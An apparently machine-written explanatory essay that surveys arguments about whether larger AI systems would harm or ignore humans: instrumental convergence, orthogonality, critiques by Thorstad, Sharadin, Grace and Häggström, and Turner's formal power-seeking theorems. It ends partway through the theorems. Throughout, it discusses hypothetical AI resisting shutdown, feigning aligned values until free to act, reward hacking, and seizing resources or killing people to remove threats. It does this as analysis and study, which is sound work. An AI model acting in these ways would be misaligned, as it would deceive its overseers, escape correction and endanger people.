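# Does greater scale give AI systems reasons to harm or ignore humans?

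## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Researchers who worry about advanced artificial intelligence have long argued over whether a system far larger than today's would harm humans, spare them or ignore them. The argument is mostly about motives. For example, suppose an AI system a million times larger than any that exists now wants only to prove theorems and has no hostility toward anyone. What, if anything, would it want from humans?

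An AI system that aims only to prove theorems, and doesn't care about people, would still depend on them heavily at first. People own the computers it runs on, pay for the electricity, and can stop its work by switching it off. Their cooperation, or at least their staying out of the way, is therefore useful to it. If it ever became able to build and power its own machines, it would need people less, but they would still occupy land, consume energy, and be able to interfere. Some conclude from the system's indifference that it would leave humanity alone, while others conclude that it would kill everyone, so the answer depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

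### Where the question comes from

The statistician I. J. Good described a machine of this kind in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His "ultraintelligent machine" far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, including the design of machines, so it could design better ones. He expected the first to contain "vast artificial neural circuitry", and today's leading AI systems are artificial neural networks. His opening sentence says that human survival depends on building such a machine early. But Good attached the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. That condition concerns the machine's goals, and it is not obvious that any level of intelligence would settle those.

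Four decades later, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro chose a deliberately harmless example, a robot that plays chess. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he argued that without special precautions the robot would resist attempts to turn it off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety. In the transcript of his *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he reasoned that a robot that is off plays no more chess, so any action that lets someone turn it off scores very badly by the robot's own standard. The robot would avoid such actions even if nobody had programmed it to fear death. He compared the result to "a human sociopath obsessed with playing chess".

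The most quoted sentence in the debate comes from Yudkowsky (2008), in the chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), wrote that an AI with the technology to rearrange matter at will neither hates you nor loves you, "but you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". All three writers were reasoning about machines that nobody had built.

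### The meanings of scale

"A million times larger" could describe at least six different machines. Scale is the amount of something that goes into a system or that the system runs on, and the somethings vary:

| What grows | A million-fold increase, for the theorem prover |
|---|---|
| Parameters, the numbers inside a neural network that training adjusts | A network with a million times as many adjustable numbers |
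| Training data | A million times as many proofs and other text to learn from |
| Training computation, the arithmetic that goes into training | A million times the arithmetic before it attempts its first theorem |
| Running computation, the arithmetic it spends on a task afterwards | A search through a million times as many possible steps for each proof |
| Copies | A million identical provers at work side by side |
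| Physical size | A million times the chips, buildings and power supply |

These measures of scale are loosely linked. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters times the amount of data, so increasing each a thousandfold increases computation about a millionfold. More efficient chips can also increase computation without any new buildings.

Speed and numbers are also different from better thinking. MIRI's *Intelligence Explosion FAQ* makes the point with a hypothetical computer simulation of an entire human brain. Run the simulation a million times faster than life and it thinks faster than any human, though no better; copy it and many of it can work on separate problems at once. (One second at that speed holds about eleven and a half days of human thought. The FAQ gives 31 years, which would take a speed-up of a billion.)

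Copying also makes it unclear how many systems there are. Nick Bostrom suggests in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that for software it may make more sense to count by final values than by bodies or memories. By that count, a million provers with one aim are close to being one system, and losing any single copy need not matter much to it.

Capability is how well a system performs tasks, and it has to be measured separately from size. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a summary of a report by more than 100 experts, attributes recent progress to more computing power, better algorithms, and larger and higher-quality datasets. Better algorithms and higher-quality data aren't scale in any of the six senses, so a system can gain capability without growing. It can also grow enormously and gain little capability if something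 else was limiting its performance.

A superintelligence is a system that greatly exceeds the best humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. A system that could prove theorems better than any living mathematician but do nothing else would not qualify, and it would not know how to gain control of a power station. The arguments about motives toward humans concern systems with wide capability, which a larger system does not necessarily have.

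### Agents and what they want

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about some outcome. Omohundro uses nearly this definition for an intelligent system, and says he doesn't care whether it is built from neural networks, theorem provers or anything else. Saying that an agent "wants" an outcome means only that it picks the actions likely to produce it, whether or not it has feelings.

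Much software isn't an agent in any useful sense. A program that receives a conjecture, returns a proof and halts has no goal that depends on receiving another conjecture. The machine in the opening example was assumed to have a goal, which is for there to be more proofs. Its size doesn't give it that goal. Either someone built it to pursue proofs over time or its training happened to make it do so.

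An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps to achieve something else. For the prover, proving theorems is a final goal and getting electricity is an instrumental one. Instrumental convergence is the claim that very different final goals would lead to some of the same instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources. *Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to drivers with different destinations, almost all of whom have to stop for fuel.

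Omohundro calls such goals "drives". Bostrom finds the word misleading, because people can act on a reason without having a drive. Most people fill in a tax return this way. He also argues that a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognize the instrumental reasons it has. A less intelligent theorem prover might have good reason to secure its electricity supply but fail to recognize it. *An Aristotelian ontology of instrumental goals* (2025) argues that researchers have catalogued instrumental goals and asked when they emerge, but have largely not examined what kind of thing they are. That criticism is fair, and for the question of harm it helps to distinguish between having a reason, recognizing it, and acting on it despite reasons not to.

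### Why intelligence does not settle the goal

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so a very intelligent system could care only about theorems. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. The thesis is therefore compatible with the view that a fully *rational* being would see moral truths and act on them, since a machine might plan superbly and still lack that further faculty. Bostrom also lists exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold very complicated goals. A system may also need some processing power to connect a goal to its decisions, without which it wouldn't count as having the goal. And a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid won't stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it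 would be easy to give a superintelligence a chosen goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects humans.

If complicated goals need more capacity, as in the first exception, then a larger system can hold goals that a smaller one can't. Concern for human beings in all their variety is a complicated goal, so growth could make it possible for a system to have that concern. The thesis doesn't imply that the system will have it.

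The thesis therefore leaves open whether large systems will be callous or benevolent toward humans. Bostrom says that a benevolent superintelligence is possible, although he thinks it is probably easier to build one that cares only about the decimals of pi. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes only that reasoning very well about means doesn't guarantee that a system values human welfare or dislikes power. To conclude that such a system probably does neither, one needs evidence about how developers actually make these systems.

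*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the thesis itself by criticizing the paperclip maximizer, Bostrom's stock example of an AI that turns the Earth into paperclips because it has no other goal. The paper argues that such scenarios are highly unrealistic because they completely separate intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive and flourish, so evolved intelligence has values built in from the start. That seems right about organisms, but it is a weaker objection to a claim about which machines are possible. It also doesn't show that an intelligent system's values would benefit humans, since a wolf's intelligence has values built in too, and they don't benefit the deer. The objection has some force against the habit of imagining goals picked at random. The process that produces a capable system also shapes what the system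 wants, and bizarre single-minded goals may be rare among the systems people actually build.

### Four routes to harm, and two ways to ignore someone

There are four ways in which an AI could come to harm people, and only one involves ill will.

An AI is hostile if human suffering or death is among its final goals. The theorem prover isn't hostile by this definition. MIRI acknowledges that bad programming could produce a malevolent machine but thinks other routes are more likely.

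Harm can also be a side effect. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Nate Soares of MIRI imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with equipment to collect its energy. The Earth freezes, even though the AI has taken nothing from it. A reader's reply to the essay offers a less exotic version, in which development at the greatest possible speed would wreck the human habitat and incidentally kill a lot of people. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* likewise counts industrial expansion as a main reason humans might die.

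The third route is the use of people's resources, as in Yudkowsky's remark about atoms. Soares argues that the Earth's minute share of the solar system's energy wouldn't give an AI a reason to leave it alone, because the AI could harvest both the biosphere and the Sun. If it gave no weight to the living things involved, it would have a reason to harvest the biosphere as long as doing so yielded more energy than it used.

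The last route is removing a threat. Humans might switch the machine off. They might also build a second superintelligence that could compete with the first, and Soares thinks this alone would be enough reason for the first to act. Redwood Research adds that killing large numbers of people might make a takeover easier or help keep power afterwards, and that failed takeover attempts could also kill many. Bostrom mentions this route and the previous one in a footnote: "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources."

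These routes probably respond to scale in different ways. The motive to remove a threat should be strongest while the AI is small enough for people to stop it, and fade as it outgrows any human opposition. An AI with this motive might also stop short of killing people, since those who can't interfere are no longer a threat. Side effects and the demand for resources, by contrast, grow with the physical size of whatever the AI builds.

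An AI could also hurt people without ignoring them, by caring about them in the wrong way. MIRI's FAQ describes a hypothetical machine that is told to maximize happiness and rewires human brains so that people are happiest sitting quietly in jars. That machine is misaligned, meaning that it has goals or behaviour that its developers did not intend and people would not want.

An indifferent AI is one whose final goals give no weight, positive or negative, to what happens to humans. Such a system might be said to "ignore" people, which can mean either leaving them alone or acting without regard to them, as when a driver ignores a pedestrian. People can die from the second kind of ignoring. Soares gives the example of horses, whose numbers fell dramatically after the car arrived. The horses that remain are there because people like having them around. Indifference by itself implies only the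 second kind of ignoring. An indifferent AI would leave people alone only if something else were also true, for example if it wanted nothing from the places where people live or gained something by holding back.

A system can be indifferent to people and still pay attention to them. A theorem prover that doesn't care about people but knows they control its power supply has good reason to study them closely.

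### The three links

The claim that greater scale gives AI systems reasons to harm humans has three steps: more scale brings more capability; capability, together with almost any final goal, gives a system a reason to acquire resources; and that reason leads to harm. Some dangers don't require all three. A hostile AI already has a motive, and a large enough industrial complex could ruin its surroundings with no agent in charge. But the theorem prover's goal is harmless in itself, so the argument that it would harm humans needs all three steps to hold.

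Researchers can test the first link directly by training systems of different sizes and measuring how error and performance change. Models of self-improvement are also relevant, since a capable system might be able to drive its own further growth. None of this work addresses motives. Even a perfectly regular relation between computation and mathematical skill would not show whether the system wants anything.

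Work on the second link relies mostly on philosophical argument and mathematical models. These can show exactly what an idealized agent would have reason to do, given a goal and a set of options, but they can't establish that a large neural network resembles that agent. That requires testing whether the goals that AI models express become more consistent as the models grow. Even the theoretical conclusions can be cautious. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* argues that if most possible final goals favour power-seeking, people shouldn't be *extremely* confident before deployment that their own system will refrain. This is a much weaker claim than a prediction that the system will seek power.

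Estimates of what an AI would give up by sparing humanity, staged experiments in which harming someone serves a model's goal, and real incidents all bear on the third link. This link also attracts the strongest doubts. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) denies that anyone has shown that AI goals would go wrong badly enough to cause catastrophe. One familiar example is a simple system that learned to collect keys when it should have been opening chests. The paper points out that any current language model can explain why that is a mistake. That is true, but explaining a goal is a capability and having it is a motive, and the orthogonality thesis distinguishes the two. The paper's stronger argument is that failures in very simple systems are poor evidence for catastrophic failures in sophisticated ones.

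It also grants that a system with harmful aims would have reason to hide them, which makes good behaviour in a test hard to interpret. Good behaviour can mislead even without deceit. Bostrom describes a machine that calculates pi and cooperates with people for as long as cooperation yields more digits. It would behave flawlessly until it expected to get more digits by destroying them.

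## The argument that almost any goal gives a reason to acquire resources

Bostrom describes a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi. It would harm people only if it expected to calculate more digits by doing so. Bostrom and Omohundro are the main sources of the argument that it often would expect this, and that a machine with nearly any other goal would also often expect harming people to help achieve that goal.

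Omohundro argues that a system that seeks goals will try to model and improve its own workings. Once it is improving itself, it will try to clarify its goals and will write them down as a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number according to how much the system values it. A system that chooses by such a rule behaves roughly like the rational agent of economics textbooks, and Omohundro expects it to protect itself, acquire resources and use them efficiently. He describes these drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so a designer might still counteract them.

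Bostrom needs less than this. His version can be laid out in four steps, and the agent doesn't have to improve itself or have a utility function:

1. The agent has a final goal that reaches some way into the future.
2. For a wide range of such goals, in a wide range of situations, the same few things would raise the chance of success.
3. A sufficiently intelligent agent recognizes this.
4. So many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things, whatever their final goals.

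Nothing in these steps mentions people. To get from here to harm, one has to add that people own some of the things in question, or could prevent the agent from getting them. Bostrom lists five things that he thinks almost any agent would have a reason to want, and he qualifies each of them:

| Instrumental goal | Why it helps | When the reason weakens |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists later can keep working for its goal | The agent has copies that will carry on |
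| Keeping its final goals | A future self with other goals would work for something else | Another party offers a good enough deal for changing them |
| Better thinking | Better decisions make success more likely | Good advice is available, or knowledge costs more than it returns |
| Better technology | The same inputs yield more of what the agent wants | Development costs more than it will ever save |
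| Resources | Physical projects need matter and energy | Expansion is expensive, or rivals already hold whatever is in reach |

The qualifications matter. Bostrom gives the sea squirt as an example of an animal with no further use for intelligence. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and digests part of its own brain.

### The theorem prover as it becomes more capable

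If the theorem prover has only modest ability and runs on rented servers, it has a reason to acquire more computing time, which would help it find proofs. But it has almost no reason to acquire a mountain, because it can't turn rock into computers and buying the mountain would use up money that could pay for servers. Bostrom accepts that expansion may often not be worthwhile for agents that lack the technology to acquire resources easily or to make something useful out of raw matter.

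Now suppose the prover becomes extremely good at engineering. The value of a resource depends on what its owner can make from it, so a system that can build chip factories from ore has a use for the ore. It could also use the sunlight that falls on farmland for power. Bostrom thinks that with mature technology, matter, energy and space could serve almost any goal. The prover therefore has a reason to acquire far more of the world's resources than before, even though its goal hasn't changed.

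Resources also become easier to acquire. Bostrom's example is the von Neumann probe, a spacecraft that builds copies of itself from whatever materials it finds. The first successful probe would take a lot of effort to produce, but its descendants would take almost none, so an AI could have reason to settle other star systems even if each one added very little to its goal. Bostrom applies this even to an AI that cares only about its home planet, since it could use distant resources to calculate better plans for that planet or to defend it.

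A more capable prover can also remove more obstacles, so keeping its operators satisfied becomes one option among several. Bostrom's conclusion about unlimited acquisition is mainly about a "singleton", an agent with no serious rivals or opposition. If there are rivals of similar strength, he says, expansion may not be worthwhile, and the strategic considerations are complicated in ways nobody fully understands. The relevant measure is therefore capability relative to rivals. A prover a million times larger might have less freedom to act among equally enlarged competitors than a modest one would have with no competitors.

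It is not clear that having several superintelligences instead of one would help people. The online companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that they could form a coalition and divide the resources among themselves. The coalition would have the same reason as a single AI to keep newcomers out.

If the argument is right, weak systems will mostly not seek resources beyond what their tasks need, because the gain wouldn't justify the effort. Their restraint is therefore poor evidence about what more capable systems would do, which makes the argument hard to test on existing systems.

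The argument is usually called "instrumental convergence", a term many people who work on AI don't know. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of it. Even if the 111 were a random sample of the field, the margin of error would be about eight percentage points either way. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with ideas of this kind, and Field concludes that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start by explaining the concepts. But people who are already worried are more likely to read about the subject, so the correlation doesn't show that learning the argument would persuade anyone, and someone can know the argument well and still reject it.

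### Having a use for power and pursuing it

The philosopher David Thorstad rejects it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He thinks that Bostrom's thesis runs two claims together, and that the case for catastrophe needs a much stronger one:

- *Goal Realization*: some things would make success more likely for a wide range of goals, in a wide range of situations.
- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
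- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law, and isn't willing to sacrifice these for money. He does pursue money up to a point, and hopes to be paid every month. Far fewer people would rob a bank than work for pay, and hardly any try to take over the world. He thinks people don't try this partly because they expect to fail, but also because most of them find the prospect of ruling the world rather unappealing.

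Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, makes nearly the same point with the example of a father who needs some power to look after his children. It doesn't follow that more power is always better for him. Svarc adds that more capable agents may have more complicated goals, which could include deferring to humanity or avoiding violent conflict. We can't infer from instrumental convergence how an AI would trade off power against goals like these.

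The bank robbery example shows a gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit, but it depends on Thorstad's values. If he didn't care about other people or the law, the main thing keeping him out of the bank would be the risk of getting caught, which he has stipulated away. The gap is much narrower for an indifferent AI, though the effort and resources required, or a conflicting goal, might still hold it back. The example therefore does little to reassure us about indifferent agents. But it does show that instrumental convergence can't establish that an AI would be indifferent in the first place, and much depends on whether it would be.

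A defender could also say that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is a stronger claim than the argument needs. The argument Thorstad criticizes comes from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who argues that people will have the means and the incentive to build powerful AI agents, that aligned ones will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that look attractive to use, and that *some* of the misaligned ones will seek power over humans, eventually to a catastrophic extent. This doesn't require a wide range of agents to seek power, since one would be enough if it were sufficiently powerful. But a defender who makes this reply needs evidence about how particular systems come to have their goals, in addition to the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

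### How badly the goals would have to go wrong

The usual evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe is that training can give AI systems goals that nobody intended. Thorstad calls this reasoning the argument from misalignment. Its premises are that people will soon deploy many misaligned agents and that such agents would be likely to pursue power to a catastrophic degree.

He objects that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, and nobody would have much to fear from it. A dangerous system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or else value something else so highly that it would accept human disempowerment to get more of it. (The theorem prover, as described, meets both conditions.)

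One way to get such a system is to reward the wrong thing. Developers often can't measure exactly what they want, so they reward something close to it. Thorstad mentions an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of *visibly* unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence whose goal is to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It gives every living person tumours so that it can run more trials.

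A system can also learn the wrong goal from the right rewards, if both goals lead to the same behaviour during training. The key collector that ignored chests is one case. Another agent, trained where trees were plentiful, learned to chop them as fast as possible, and in new environments it chopped until the forest was gone.

Thorstad grants that such failures happen but doubts that they will become catastrophic. A goal written as a simple formula will leave out something important, but a language model can understand an instruction much as a person would. He put Russell's case to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that he describes as far from the best, and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up its research. It answered no and gave moral reasons. He also expects systems to generalize wrongly less often as they grow more capable and encounter a wider range of environments,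 as happens with people.

If he is right about this, scale makes goals better. But the exchange with GPT-4o is weak support. The model was answering about a hypothetical case in which a refusal had no downside for it, and OpenAI trains its models to answer such questions acceptably. A deceptive system could have given the same answer.

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts frames the disagreement more usefully, in terms of the distance *d* between human values and the values that an AI learns from training. People's values differ from each other, so *d* doesn't have to be zero for things to turn out acceptably. Grace compares learning values to learning faces. An image generator trained on many photographs almost never leaves out the nose, as a child drawing from memory might. Likewise, *d* should shrink as the training data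 grow, and with enough examples it might be very small.

Her exception is a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the values its developers want until it is free to act on its own. Its real values could be almost anything, so *d* could be enormous. More data of the same kind might not help, because the system would behave well on all of it. How often training would produce such a system is an empirical question, and we can learn very little about it from the tomatoes and trees.

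### Goals that a system can finish

Theorem proving suits the argument well because there are always more theorems to prove. Many goals aren't like that. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, gives the example of wanting to buy a stick of gum right now at the corner store. Someone with a dollar is just as likely to succeed as someone with a million. He also mentions humble goals, such as wanting to be middle-class, which great wealth would defeat.

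Bostrom had considered something similar in a footnote about an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. Suppose the AI is an expected utility maximizer, meaning that it always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted value. After making the paperclips, it can't be certain that it made 32 good ones, so it checks. Say that one check leaves it 99.9% sure, and that another would make it 99.99% sure. The second check is worth only 0.09% of the goal's total value, but the AI will still do it if it doesn't have to sacrifice anything else it cares about. It would then have a reason to acquire more resources for more checks.

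This depends heavily on the AI giving no weight to the resources each check uses. If it cared even slightly about saving electricity, it would stop after a few rounds, and so would an AI that accepted any result that was good enough. The gum is safe for another reason. The buyer wants it right now, so there isn't time to get rich first. Grace makes the general point with a chess player who cares most about winning the current timed game and so shouldn't spend that time gathering resources to invest in playing better. She thinks drastic plans make sense only for an agent that cares enough about the distant future. People rarely plan a hundred years ahead, and she thinks companies may have limited reason to train AI systems to care that much about the distant future.

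Valuing the future less doesn't always put an end to expansion, however. Suppose an agent multiplies the value of anything by a factor *g*, less than one, for each year that it has to wait. A probe costs *c* to launch and brings in resources worth *r* after *n* years. If the launch is *t* years away, the cost counts today as *c* × *g*^*t* and the return as *r* × *g*^(*t*+*n*). The launch is worthwhile if

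*r* × *g*^*n* > *c*.

The launch date *t* no longer appears in the formula. Bostrom makes this point in words, and concludes that an agent with a steady discount rate won't lose interest in expansion just because time passes. But under the same formula, a very impatient agent, or one whose returns take too long to arrive, would never begin expanding. Greater capability lowers *c* and shortens *n*, so a system could start to find expansion worthwhile as it became more capable, even if it became no more patient.

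### Compared with what?

Sharadin's main argument concerns what it means for an action to promote a goal. An obvious answer is that the action raises the probability of success, but one then has to say what the probability is being compared with. It can't always be the probability of success if the agent does nothing. Sharadin imagines a job applicant who will get the job as long as they do nothing further. Doing nothing clearly promotes the goal, yet it can't be more likely to succeed than doing nothing. He therefore compares actions in pairs. Doing A rather than B promotes a goal G if

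P(G | A) > P(G | B).

Bostrom's conclusion therefore needs to specify the alternative to acquiring extreme resources. Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than none, but agents rarely face that choice. It would be much more worrying if almost any goal gave a reason to acquire extreme resources rather than moderate ones, but the stick of gum example shows that many goals don't. Sharadin illustrates this with a man called Brett who, almost whatever he wants, has a reason to cook and eat people rather than cook and eat poison. That makes Brett dangerous only if those are his only two options.

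Sharadin also considers the view that an action promotes a goal by making the world more like one in which the goal is achieved. On this view, for example, counting one more grain of sand promotes the goal of counting them all, but getting more resources doesn't promote a goal unless having them is part of the goal. Saving money would then do nothing to promote the goal of owning a house, which is hard to believe. As Sharadin acknowledges, defenders of this view usually appeal to probability as well.

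Open-ended goals are harder for Sharadin's argument, and he partly concedes the point. A system that calculates pi could always use more computers, so having extreme resources seems better for it than having moderate ones. He replies that nobody has shown that most goals are open-ended, or that superintelligent agents are likely to have such goals. He also distinguishes having resources from pursuing them. He would be happy to have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them. Trying to get extreme resources is difficult and could fail disastrously, so an agent might do better to aim lower.

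The reply about pursuit is persuasive for people and for a theorem prover on rented servers. If the prover tried to take over a power grid, it would probably fail and be switched off. But this risk falls as an agent becomes more capable, so the reply is weakest for the systems that people are worried about. Bostrom's singleton would hardly face the risk.

The point about how many goals are open-ended doesn't weaken in this way. But counting possible goals can't settle it, because companies don't choose goals at random. Grace gives the example of an AI whose sole objective is to maximize a company's revenue, a goal that no amount of revenue would complete.

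A real system might also have many goals at once. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a superintelligence with perhaps ten million strange preferences. If even one of them were insatiable, the system would have a use for almost any resource it could get. But as Svarc suggests, a complicated set of goals might include some that protect people. The system's behavior would depend on how strong each preference was, and the argument for instrumental convergence gives no way to determine those strengths.

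### Intelligence without a wish to dominate

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, and the psychologist Steven Pinker have argued that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that humans have both because of how they evolved. They think a machine could be highly intelligent and have no interest in ruling anyone, unless its designers gave it one.

Bostrom would agree with much of this. He warns against reading human motives into machines, and thinks an AI could be less like us than an alien, since the alien would have evolved. But the theorem prover doesn't need a wish to dominate to have a reason to acquire resources, just as Omohundro's chess-playing robot didn't need a fear of death to resist being switched off. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also argues that the danger comes from indifference rather than malice. It adds that a superintelligence with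 open-ended goals would have a reason to act soon, before humans could build a rival, and that from the outside this would look a lot like a wish to dominate.

LeCun and Pinker are right that cleverness alone wouldn't make an AI hungry for power. But if a machine lacks our taste for power because it didn't evolve, it may lack our sympathy for the same reason. (Language models learn from human writing, and might pick up either.)

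### Whether a general intelligence would reconsider its goal

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon think that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people say that a superintelligence would be beyond human control, they mean general intelligence, which covers everything that humans can think about. When they say that any level of intelligence can go with any goal, they mean instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding means to an end. Since humans can think about ethics, Müller and Cannon argue that a generally intelligent AI could reflect on its goal and see that it wasn't worth killing everyone for.

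Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligence whose goal is to win at the board game Go. People who worry about AI risk readily suppose it would realize that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could improve its chances by killing all humans. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realize that killing all humans is bad.

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied to them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argued that the AI could have this thought without accepting it. For an agent that cares only about Go, "bad" means "leads to fewer wins", so killing all humans isn't bad in that sense if it doesn't reduce the number of wins. If "bad" is instead defined independently of the agent's goal, for example as "increases suffering", the AI might agree that the killing would be bad and still not care. It would judge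 any change of goal by the goal it already had, so it would normally keep that goal.

Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might order a paperclip maximizer to switch to preserving ecosystems, threaten to destroy every paperclip it could find if the maximizer refused, and promise to make 10^17 paperclips if it obeyed. The maximizer would agree because doing so would lead to the most paperclips.

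The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a paperclip maximizer couldn't work out that ecosystems are more valuable than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it changed its goal for that reason, its goal had never been to maximize paperclips. He later admits that this is a little circular, since it assumes that a system can have a stable final goal of that kind. The answer also has little practical use. If an AI reflected and became kinder, Häggström could say that kindness had been implicit in its goal all along, but people need to know in advance whether they have built that sort of AI.

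Häggström grants that Müller and Cannon could be right if three philosophical claims were all true: objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them compels the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". If it held, greater intelligence would tend to make an AI more moral. He is sceptical but doesn't rule it out, and concludes that this possibility lowers the risk without removing it. The claim about motivation looks especially doubtful, since people often do things they know to be wrong.

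Even a perfectly moral AI might not be safe for humans. Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which it is objectively true that only pleasure matters. The AI would then have strong moral reasons to replace people with matter arranged to produce more pleasure per kilogram.

### Systems that only resemble agents

Grace questions an assumption that both sides have mostly shared so far, that the AI has a goal and acts on it consistently. She calls a machine a pseudo-agent if it tends to bring about some outcome but doesn't consistently choose whatever would bring it about best. Strictly speaking, every agent is a pseudo-agent, because always finding the best action would take far more computation than any physical system can do, but some are closer to maximizers than others. A thermostat keeps a room at 68 degrees, while something much closer to a maximizer would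 renovate the house, buy research and build a mining empire to keep it there.

Grace thinks that many useful machines could stay near the thermostat end of the range. She imagines a robot that follows a huge number of rules such as "if body is in hallway, move North". It could tidy a house reliably, but it wouldn't look for strange new ways to get houses tidied, because none of its rules would lead it to.

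Some people expect such systems to become more consistent over time, because an agent with inconsistent preferences does worse by its own standards and so has a reason to fix them. Grace accepts that there is some pressure to do this but doubts that it always makes a system consistent. Suppose a system prefers apples to bananas, likes bananas and oranges equally, prefers oranges to pears, and prefers pears to apples. If it notices that it is inconsistent about oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

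She also thinks that companies have reasons to avoid extreme maximizers, because an AI that relentlessly pursues a slightly wrong goal would serve them badly. But an AI that can work out how to reach an objective saves someone the trouble of doing so. In August 2022, Grace guessed that the systems of the time were more like the rule-following robot. Developers have since worked hard to build agents, so there is less reason to expect companies to be content with systems without objectives. It is still unclear how close to a maximizer a system must be before it becomes dangerous.

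Her other main doubt is about how much power intelligence brings. A Stone Age genius might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average American today can order drinks from across the oceans. Most of the difference comes from the society around them. The Manhattan Project took a hundred thousand people several years, and Grace sees no reason to expect an AI somewhat more intelligent than a person to match that effort on its own. People would also have their own AI tools, which would narrow the gap. If AI systems did paid work, the money would probably go to their owners.

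These points are convincing for a single system somewhat more intelligent than a person, but less so for a million copies of it, which could divide up the work and share what they learned, as a society does. Grace allows that many AI systems together might be more capable than a large number of people, and her best guess is that they would be better than humans at absorbing information and coordinating. Even so, the copies would start without property or legal rights, and people could decline to grant them any.

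## Mathematical models of agents that seek power

The argument for instrumental convergence relies on phrases such as "almost any goal" and "a wide range of situations", which are too vague to test. Several researchers have therefore built mathematical models that define these phrases precisely, and have proved theorems about what idealized agents would do. Each theorem holds only for agents and worlds that meet its assumptions, so much of the dispute is about whether a real AI system would meet them.

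### States, rewards and power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) built the best-known of these models in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. It is a Markov decision process, the standard framework for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from numerical rewards. The world has a finite set of states. In each state the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probability of each possible next state. A reward function *R* represents the agent's goal by giving every state a number. The agent discounts later rewards by a factor *g* for each step, as in the earlier example of launching probes. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest discounted total.

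Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and they measure it by averaging over goals:

POWER(*s*, *g*) = ((1 − *g*)/*g*) × average of [*V*(*s*, *g*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*(*s*, *g*) is the highest total discounted reward an agent can earn starting from state *s*, and the average is over a chosen distribution of reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for starting in *s*, which the agent can't control. The fraction in front stops the result from growing without limit as *g* approaches one.

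Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. A machine that has shut down stays in one state forever and gets that state's reward, which averages 1/2, so its power is 1/2. A machine in a room with two states can settle in the better one. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so this machine's power is 2/3.

Some goals do favour shutdown, such as a reward function that gives 1 to the shutdown state and 0 to everything else. To define "most" goals, Turner and colleagues take a reward function and shuffle which state gets which number. All the shuffled versions together form a family, which they call an orbit. One position has more power than another for most goals if, in every orbit, at least as many versions favour the first position as favour the second. Ties count for neither side. This is a little weaker than the everyday meaning of "most", since it allows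 an even split.

The two main theorems concern the options an agent has in a given state. Let *F*(*s*) be the set of futures the agent can bring about from state *s*. A future records how often the agent visits each state, with later visits discounted. The set *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′) if swapping the names of some states turns every future in *F*(*s*′) into one in *F*(*s*).

- Extra options bring power: POWER(*s*, *g*) ≥most POWER(*s*′, *g*) whenever *F*(*s*) contains a copy of *F*(*s*′).
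- Keeping options open tends to be optimal: if the futures that follow action *a* contain a copy of those that follow action *a*′, then P(*a* is optimal) ≥most P(*a*′ is optimal).

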